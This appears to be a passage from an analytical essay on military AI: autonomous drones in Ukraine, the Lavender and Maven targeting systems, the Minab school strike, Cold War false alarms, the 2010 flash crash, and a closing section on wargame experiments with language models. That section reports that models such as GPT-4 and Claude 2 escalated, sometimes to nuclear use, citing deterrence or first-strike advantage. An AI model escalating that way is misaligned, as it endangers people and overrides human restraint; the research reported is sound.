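UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, states that Kokhanovskyy's word is the only evidence for the deaths. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones, was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, so an impressive story could help his business. But the story is awkward for a government that officially doesn't use such weapons, which makes pure invention a little less likely. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and Gerald Mako thinks it probably won't (*Fully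 Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

Mako also explains why better evidence may never appear. A drone without a data link leaves no operator's log or recorded video feed for investigators to examine. It could store pictures on board, but an attack drone normally destroys its memory when it explodes.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, people delegated less judgment than the name "Terminator mode" implies, because an order to hit everything in an area leaves little to decide. Artillery fired into the same area would also kill indiscriminately, though the quadcopters could find someone the shells would have missed. The rule itself is the worrying part. As Kokhanovskyy describes it, it makes no exception for a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, so a drone that killed one would be following its instructions.

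### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that neither side was using AI drones at scale. By September 2026 Beskrestnov was telling interviewers that Russia had put AI on its cheapest drone, the Molniya, along the entire front. The Molniya is a small winged drone that looks like a model aeroplane.

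On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone killed three people in an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Drone experts and Ukrainian officers told Kramer that the operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. Once it was close, the software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks. The drone then flew into a wall and exploded before reaching its target.

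The drones had cameras but no antennas. About six were flying together and none was transmitting, according to the evidence summarized in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). That makes radio control very unlikely, but a drone flying to preset coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. Investigators also found Jetson Orin computers in the debris, and Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But a Jetson might be used only to match terrain for navigation.

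The code is stronger evidence. The computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they found the stored terrain images on it, along with the kinds of target the drone was meant to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. A drone flying to preset coordinates would not need such a list.

Readers have to rely on the officials' account of what the code contained. The reporters photographed computers from two drones that had not exploded, but Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Part of the case rests on that drone's resemblance to the others. The evidence is still far stronger than it was for the 2024 test, because there is debris to examine and a manufacturer has identified a part. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and says Russia had been testing these drones in the city since May. Bondar told Kramer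 that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

The term "killer AI" covers events with different causes. In this attack, a person chose the petrol station. Local air-defence officials say Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks, and also at military recruitment centres, though it isn't clear why. Whoever planned the attack sent explosives to a civilian site in a city and equipped the drone to look for tanks of flammable gas, which could kill civilians even if the software worked as intended.

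The software chose only what to hit at the station. People had delegated that choice to it, but the decision that put civilians in danger came earlier.

The collision was an ordinary navigation malfunction, and a human pilot could have hit the same wall. The collision probably determined who died, though nobody can know how many people the drone would have killed if it had reached the tanks.

### A "Terminator" or a preprogrammed tool

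Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences of Zaporizhzhia, told Kramer that in a few years "we will be living in a 'Terminator' movie", because machines are deciding to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the same drone as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

Minaiev is right about the decision to strike. His alarm isn't surprising, because he has to defend a city against drones that he can't stop by jamming a radio link. But unlike the machines in the *Terminator* films, which make war on the people who built them, this drone flew towards the station its operators had chosen and looked for the kind of object they had trained it to find.

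Kushnikov's description better explains where the drone's aim came from. But "preprogrammed" is a little too reassuring, because it suggests that the programmers knew what would happen. They knew the category of target, and they probably had a good idea of where the tanks stood at this station. They would have known much less if they had told the drone to search a whole district for anything that looked like a tank.

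Neither the 2024 test nor the Zaporizhzhia strike could have shown a revolt, because these drones had no link through which anyone could try to correct them. The designers left the link out to prevent enemy interference, which also left their own side unable to stop an attack.

### Could such weapons spare civilians?

An artillery shell fired at a parked army truck still lands if the truck drives off and a bus takes its place, but a drone with a detector might distinguish the two. Kramer reports that some experts therefore argue that future weapons should have to carry AI, because even an imperfect decision before impact is safer than none. Azhnyuk, a developer, goes further in BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, saying that a computer can see a target sooner than a person can and be more agile. The article is discussing drones that intercept other drones, an easier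 case because few civilians are in the air.

Human rights groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross reply that autonomous weapons leave a machine to interpret the law of war. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. But a detector only recognises shapes. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports Beskrestnov as saying that Russian systems can identify a soldier by the presence of a weapon. That would spare an unarmed passer-by, but it could also select a police officer, or a soldier who has raised his hands with a rifle still on his shoulder. A detector trained to find propane tanks won't take account of a student standing next to one unless its designers have also trained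 it to look for people and hold back.

Attackers may have little reason to take that trouble. Molfar and AIN argue that these drones are so cheap and numerous that even a 25% error rate wouldn't matter to the side launching them. Suppose that each drone hits the right object three times in four and something else the fourth time, and that the errors are independent. If an attacker sends two drones at one target, the chance that at least one hits it is

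1 − 0.25² = 0.94, or 94%.

With four drones, the chance that at least one hits the right target is 99.6%. But the expected number of wrong hits rises from half a hit with two drones to one with four. For a little more money, the attacker nearly eliminates the risk of missing the target but doubles the danger to people living nearby. The 99.6% figure is also too high, because it assumes the drones make errors independently, and they would all carry the same detector. If it mistakes a water tank for a propane tank, all four may hit the water tank.

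Engineers could plausibly build autonomous weapons that spare civilians, at least compared with unguided shells, but the claim that such weapons will spare them in practice is much less convincing. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that the pressures of battle will push aside human decisions about proportionate force and the safety of non-combatants. In Zaporizhzhia the operators used object recognition to find the most explosive thing at a petrol station. If operators choose a civilian target, a weapon that is good at telling objects apart can harm civilians more than a cruder one.

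### Kyiv, December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs in daylight with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people and injuring 47. According to Beskrestnov in NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Ukraine had covered the capital with two "domes" of jamming, one against satellite navigation and one against radio control. The radio jamming mattered because Russia had been making precise strikes on Kyiv with camera-equipped long-range drones and mesh networks, in which drones relay signals for one another (Moroziuk, *'Very difficult to defeat'*, 2026). With satellite navigation and radio control both blocked, Beskrestnov said, the drones fell back on autonomous guidance and were hitting essentially "anywhere".

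It isn't clear from this whether the drones chose targets at all. Beskrestnov says that when Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range drones that Russia used, lose remote guidance, they normally search for a target until they run out of fuel. He says Russia used a different program on 2 December. According to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Скуратов, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, that program makes the drone strike anywhere. A drone that looks for a certain type of building, as the one in Zaporizhzhia did, is selecting a target, but one that dives on whatever lies below when it loses its signal is not. In September, Beskrestnov had still called AI target recognition on Shaheds "a question of time". Russia may have added it within three months, or some of these drones may have been much cruder than the word "autonomous" suggests.

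Beskrestnov's evidence was the scattered pattern of the hits, but others see a deliberate campaign in it. Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the Financial Times that the growing number of strikes on central Kyiv showed that Russia had changed its tactics and become more willing to take risks. Before September, Russia had rarely attacked the government and diplomatic quarter by day. Hours before a drone exploded near the German embassy, Russia had advised foreign embassies to leave Kyiv, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Advises Foreign Embassies to Leave Kyiv*. Kryzhanivska reports a third explanation, from the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia is using the daytime raids to calibrate its guidance software and judging the results from videos that residents post.

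The damage doesn't settle how the targets were chosen. One drone damaged both the National Opera and the German embassy, which stand opposite each other, so they may not have been two separately chosen targets. Wreckage with readable code, like that from Zaporizhzhia, would be better evidence than a map of explosions.

Even on Beskrestnov's account, the deaths resulted from human decisions as well as a malfunction. Jamming interfered with the drones' guidance, but somebody had decided beforehand what they should do when that happened, and Russia launched them at a crowded city anyway. Ukraine's jamming also moved some of the danger from the intended targets to whoever was underneath. This looks a little like one of Perrow's normal accidents, except that the people who wrote the fallback program could foresee it.

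### What the two sides say they allow

Mako reports that Ukraine officially has no weapons in service that select and attack targets without a person, and that it has supported United Nations resolutions on keeping humans involved in the use of force. UNITED24 Media reports that Defence Ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how far those rules reach. But Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

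Russia, like the United States and China, tends to resist new binding rules on such weapons, which Mako attributes to a wish to keep its flexibility and military edge. RT presented the technology as a success, citing experts who said that Russia had achieved outstanding results and that AI drones would soon be common in its army.

Ukraine may find its own rule harder to keep as Russian jamming improves. Beskrestnov expects jamming to cover all of Russia eventually, and says Ukraine's long-range drones will then need to reach their targets without satellite navigation.

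## Target lists made by software: Lavender and Maven

The drone that attacked Zaporizhzhia didn't need a person to approve its target. Lavender, an Israeli system for listing suspected militants, and Maven, the American military's main targeting software, are decision-support systems, so an officer has to approve each strike, though in practice this review can be a formality.

### A score for everyone in Gaza

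In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Engineers gave the software data about people the army already believed to be members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which characteristics these people shared and searched the rest of the population for them. Abraham cites a book by the commander of Israel's signals-intelligence unit that lists useful clues, such as belonging to a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

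Officers set the score needed to put someone on the list, and this threshold involved the same trade-off as the one in a drone's detector. At one stage the list had 37,000 names, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The list's length also depended on whom the army counted as Hamas. Abraham's sources said that under a broad definition the software began listing police officers and civil defence workers.

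The sources also said that the army checked several hundred of the names by hand, found about 10% of them wrong, and then approved the list for wide use. One officer quoted by Airwars spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to Abraham, reviewers mostly used those seconds to check that the target was a man, because the groups' fighters are men.

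Suppose one officer reviews 1,000 names at those rates:

1,000 × 10% = 100 wrong names

1,000 × 20 seconds = 20,000 seconds, or about 5 hours 33 minutes.

A wrong name comes up every 200 seconds on average, and the officer has 20 seconds to recognise it. In a list of 1,000 names, 100 would be wrong. If the officer catches half of these and rejects no correct names, 50 wrong names remain among the 950 approved, or 5.3%. To get the error rate down to 1%, the officer would have to catch 91 of the 100. Checking for a man's voice can't do that, because it misses every man the software has confused with a militant.

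A proper review was possible even with so many names. Half an hour on each of 37,000 names comes to 18,500 hours, which a hundred reviewers working eight-hour days could finish in just over three weeks. The army would have needed more analysts, or fewer strikes in the meantime. So the 20 seconds spent on each name reflects a choice about pace at least as much as a limit on what people can do.

Wrong names were only part of the danger to civilians. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander. It often struck the men at home, where their families were. If the 900 correctly listed people in the example were all junior militants, an allowance of 15 would permit up to 13,500 civilian deaths, though the real toll could be much lower. Most of this danger would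 have remained even if Lavender had been perfectly accurate, because people set the allowance.

The Israeli army denied much of this. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its analysts must examine each target independently, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm from each strike.

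The two accounts are partly compatible. A database can hold scores, and the army can require an independent examination while a tired officer spends only 20 seconds on it. But the accounts conflict on whether the software predicted who was a militant. The six officers' anonymity weakens their account, though they described their own work and several admitted to things that reflect badly on them. Records of how long reviewers kept each file open would show how long reviews took, but the army hasn't published any.

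### What Maven takes in and what it proposes

Maven started in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over much of the work. The name now usually refers to Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of data on one screen.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, lists radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications among Maven's inputs. Maven has also used Anthropic's language model Claude since late 2024, though by May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic and recruited other companies to replace it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude's role as scanning and summarising documents.

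Maven can use this material to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and rank them by importance. It can suggest which unit should strike, with which weapon and from which direction. After the strike, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike, and the commander makes the final decision.

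The pace makes this hard to do well. Airwars quotes Frank Whitworth, who then ran the agency in charge of Maven's image recognition, as saying the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He also said a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000 people who did the same job for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had to review 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds. That is more than Lavender's 20 seconds, but about the time the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado.

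Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The models have probably improved since then, but software that recognises a truck, whether in Maven or in a drone's detector, still can't tell who is in it.

During the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly,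 but the commander mistakenly judged it hostile.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, and *The Intercept* published Shabibi's attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians. Maven's image recognition arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia with US special forces, in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

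| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 come from the rise in deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (roughly 9 of 64) to one in five (a little over 30 of 153), but chance could easily produce that difference.

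Maven may well have contributed to the additional strikes, since it was supposed to help the military find more targets faster. But shortly before it arrived, the Trump administration had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a rule requiring officers to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. These changes could have led to more strikes, and deadlier ones, without any new software.

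The totals could also be too high or too low because the main source of the records changed halfway through the "after" period. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019.

A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the military may not be able to make it either. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official had said that Maven helped identify the targets of that night's strikes. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was involved, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike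 was one of those the official meant.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, acknowledges most of these problems. The title is accurate about the order of events, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the rise. Shabibi concludes more carefully that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly answers people who say it did, but the same data are too weak to show that Maven made things worse.

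The article included no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war but did not address the figures. The official count for the period is far lower than Airwars'. In early 2020, US Africa Command accepted that it had killed two civilians in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child who died in one strike in April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020).

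### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, about an hour after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, an American attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The death toll is uncertain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 deaths, including 120 children, while *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168. Iranian officials have also reported at least 175.

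The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, in a building that had once belonged to the base. According to The New York Times (2026), a fence separated the two by 2016. Satellite pictures showed that the watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had opened, and the walls were blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used that data to set the missiles' coordinates.

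In 2019 an American analyst had already noticed that the site looked different and recorded this in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The database's automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody corrected the entry.

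There were other chances to catch the mistake. Albergotti explains that Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets built up over decades, which military lawyers check. People review each target again in the day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. The comparison is most useful for finding changes that people have missed, but reviewers normally ask for it only after they have noticed something.

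The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking whether the underlying intelligence is correct. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target.

### Did AI play a part?

Early accounts said software probably didn't cause the error. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed human failure. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had compiled the target lists. Albergotti went further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

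In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, citing officials who had taken part. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays the inquiry's findings, but its headline goes well beyond them. The investigators listed outdated intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. Under orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Staff had to prepare a very large attack in a few days, and used Maven to do hours of work in minutes. Some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it gave no warning about the school.

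Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed.

The March and September accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The wrong label came from a human-maintained database, and no published evidence shows that an algorithm classified the school as military. AI seems to have contributed later, when people who might have questioned the label relied on Maven to check it. This is an unusual form of automation bias, because Maven apparently gave no assessment of the label, and staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound.

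Sources disagree on whether Maven also helped choose the school for the first day's attacks. The Decoder cites reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets that day. Klare describes the school as part of an AI-generated list, but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Albergotti's account suggests Maven did not choose it, since a fixed military site would have been on Central Command's list long before the war. Both views could be right if Maven ranked or scheduled a target that people had listed years earlier.

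The full report might answer this, but O'Connor reported at the end of November that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings. Officials had told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. A related intelligence review was also delayed, according to a CNN story relayed in the summer by The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

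### The case for these systems

Supporters argue that software gives commanders more information. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift through huge amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The argument has some merit, since Maven found the vehicle that people missed at Barisha, and a system that searched everything the United States knew about Minab should have found the analyst's note from 2019.

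But the software at Barisha helped find something to attack, whereas the information missing at Minab was a reason to hold back, and nobody had connected it to the target database. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them". Palantir's update after Minab supports Lewis, since the company could evidently build such a check once there was enough reason to. The defence is harder to make for Lavender, because more data about phones and contacts can improve its scores but won't give a reviewer time to look for evidence that a particular man is innocent.

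Faster correction is another promised benefit. Software can apply a fix everywhere at once, whereas an army has to retrain its analysts one by one. But someone must first discover the error, and the three records are poor on this point. The note about Minab went unused for seven years. In Somalia, the military acknowledged two deaths where Airwars counted dozens, so it did not learn from most of the alleged mistakes. Maven can review the damage after a strike and draw up a new list in minutes, but that mainly helps to correct a missed target, not to discover that the target was a school. Lewis considers the failure to discover errors a bigger risk than the choice between human and machine decisions, because a military that doesn't check the results can't know whether its tools are helping.

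The last part of the defence is that people remain responsible. This is formally true of all three records, because officers approved the strikes. But approval can become nominal in more than one way. Lavender's reviewers had too little time. The reviewers at Minab had too little information. Time was short there at the end, but the building had been on file for years and analysts had looked at it repeatedly. Giving the last reviewer an hour instead of a minute would have achieved little if they had spent it looking at the same old picture, though it might have been enough time for an internet search.

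So the case that these systems could make strikes safer is much stronger than the case that they already have. Connecting Maven to every relevant database and requiring it to search for signs of civilians would probably prevent some mistakes like Minab.

### Why the last person to approve gets the blame

Nothing in these records suggests that Lavender or Maven pursued an aim of its own. Officers set Lavender's threshold, and former officials told O'Connor that the systems in Iran had largely done what their programmers intended. The remaining question is which people are to blame, and the person who approved the strike is the easiest to identify.

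An officer's approval of a target is recorded with a name and a time. The work before it involves far more people, including thousands of analysts and database managers across several agencies, and each can say that somebody else was supposed to check. The software company can say that it didn't supply the data. Military doctrine also gives the commander the final duty to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. If records don't show whether AI proposed a target, as in al-Rawi's case, investigators can examine the officer's decision more easily than the software's contribution.

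The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation that bought it. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the second Patriot shootdown was close to an example of this.

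Still, there are good reasons to hold the approver responsible. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. If commanders could blame the software whenever a strike went wrong, they would have less reason to check its output. Shanahan's argument is convincing when a commander could have ordered a check and didn't, as may prove true of the vetting at Minab, but much less so for a junior officer who has a quota of names and 20 seconds for each.

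Software agents could make this harder. Davidovic points out that an agent built on a language model can decide when to ask a person for guidance. If it doesn't ask, the officer may never learn that there was a doubtful choice. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so officers may soon be approving strikes that depend on many such choices.

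It would be fairer to assign blame according to what each person knew and could change. The 2019 analyst noticed the school and wrote it down. The officials responsible for the databases had been warned since at least 2020, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in the target database. Hegseth ordered the cuts that left one person at Central Command to work on preventing civilian harm. The officer who approved the strike may have seen only a building with a military label, but could perhaps have asked how old the picture was.

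## Escalation between automated systems: false alarms, market crashes and simulated crises

The officers who planned the Minab strike trusted a label in a database. On the night of 26 September 1983, by contrast, a Soviet officer decided not to believe a computer warning of a US missile attack, which sunlight had triggered. Like Perrow's normal accidents, such false alarms can become disasters when other systems, or hurried people, respond to them as designed.

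### Five missiles that weren't there

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The satellites were designed to detect the hot exhaust of missiles rising from American launch sites. Shortly after midnight the computer reported one launch, with its highest reliability rating, and then four more.

Petrov's job was to judge the warning and report to his superiors, who could alert the Soviet leadership. He told them it was a false alarm, though he later said he had never been certain. In later interviews he explained that he expected an American first strike to be enormous. The United States had about a thousand land-based missiles, so an attack with five made little sense. The satellite system was also new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radars detected nothing, but that was weak evidence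 at first because real missiles would not have come within their range for several more minutes.

Investigators concluded that sunlight had reflected off high clouds while the sun, a satellite and an American missile field were in an unusual alignment. The software had treated the reflections as missile exhaust.

Petrov may not have prevented a war, since his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. But Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad. An officer's confirmation would have made the computer's report much harder to dismiss. Petrov considered whether an attack with five missiles made sense, and the software had no rule for judging that. He later said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and the others had learned to give and obey orders.

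Supporters of AI in nuclear warning argue that it could pick out a real signal faster than people can and list the options for a president who has only minutes to decide. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast replied that automated systems failed several times in the Cold War and that people chose not to escalate. These cases are a good reason to keep people involved, but they don't show how reliable people are, because if someone had mistaken one of those alarms for a real attack, there might be no one left to record the failure.

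### What Perimeter automated

Soviet planners also feared that a real American strike would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was their answer. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this "dead hand" as a fast, automated system for launching nuclear weapons. The journalist David Hoffman gives a more limited account in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on a former Soviet officer, Valery Yarynich:

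1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether its links to the military command still work.
4. If it detects explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decide to retaliate, they launch command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles.

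On this account, the Soviet Union automated the detection of an attack and the delivery of the order, but people still decided whether to activate the system and whether to fire. Hoffman reports that planners considered a version without the bunker crew and rejected it. Much about Perimeter remains secret, and some accounts describe it as more automatic.

The crew's review could still have been a formality. They would have known little beyond what the sensors reported, and the system would have given them authority because nobody was left to ask.

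Yarynich nevertheless thought that Perimeter made war by mistake less likely. A leader with a guaranteed second strike can wait to see whether anything explodes, instead of firing as soon as a warning arrives for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. This argument is strong and would have applied to Petrov's alarm, but it depends on the leader trusting the system and on an enemy not setting it off by accident. CSIS warns that an attack that blinds an opponent could trigger a dead hand. Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, also needed signs of nuclear explosions, which makes such an accident less likely but would not help if the sensors were wrong.

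### Fourteen seconds in the futures market

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published that September, traces the start of the crash to a large investor selling E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. Prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt.

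At 2.32 p.m. the investor started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

Suppose that the traders resell each contract from the program four times within a minute. For every 100 contracts traded, the program sells 9 more, and together with the resales these add

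9 × (1 + 4) = 45 contracts

to the next minute's volume. That loop dies out by itself. But with eleven resales the figure is 9 × 12 = 108, so volume grows every minute even if nobody else trades. A rule that looks cautious, selling only a small share of what the market trades, becomes reckless once the market's volume depends on the program's own sales.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise.

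The pause worked because it interrupted every trader in that market at once and gave them time to check whether the prices made sense. The damage continued for a time in individual shares, where many automated traders had switched themselves off. For several minutes, some shares sold at absurd prices, including one cent for a share of the consulting firm Accenture. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of these trades.

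The selling program probably wasn't the only cause. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with pushing prices down that day by placing large fake orders, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Even so, most of the programs involved were following their instructions, and the crash could have happened without any of them being designed to cause one.

### Could a war start the same way?

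Scharre applies this lesson to weapons in *Army of None* and warns of a "flash war". Two countries in a crisis might each deploy automated systems with rules for answering an attack. If one side's system misreads a manoeuvre and fires, the other side's system fires back, and each response triggers further escalation under the other side's rules. Neither side can test how the two systems interact beforehand, because each keeps its rules secret.

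Escalation between automated systems is more dangerous in war than in trading because no authority controls both sides. An exchange can halt all its members and cancel their worst trades, but nobody can halt two armies, and deaths cannot be reversed. Rival governments can agree on hotlines or on rules for their own systems, but each has to trust the other to keep to them in a crisis.

But physical weapons are much slower than trades. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 50 minutes to cover 900 kilometres, and a Patriot launcher's crew must reload it after at most sixteen missiles. These delays give people time to notice that something has gone wrong, which helps only if they can still act. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and nobody can call it back. The argument is most convincing for cyberattacks, which need no flight time, and for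 forces that face each other at close range. It is weaker for a large conventional war, which needs fuel, ammunition and repeated orders.

People could also escalate too quickly even if they keep the final decision. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI could speed up a crisis and give leaders more information than they can absorb. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control nuclear use, and some governments and campaigners want binding bans on AI launch decisions. Neither these statements nor such bans would stop an adviser's software from recommending a threat.

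### Language models in charge of states

Nobody has observed a flash war, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how the models behave. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early experiment with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model-run country could send messages, sign trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. They cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first to justify some of these choices. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation.

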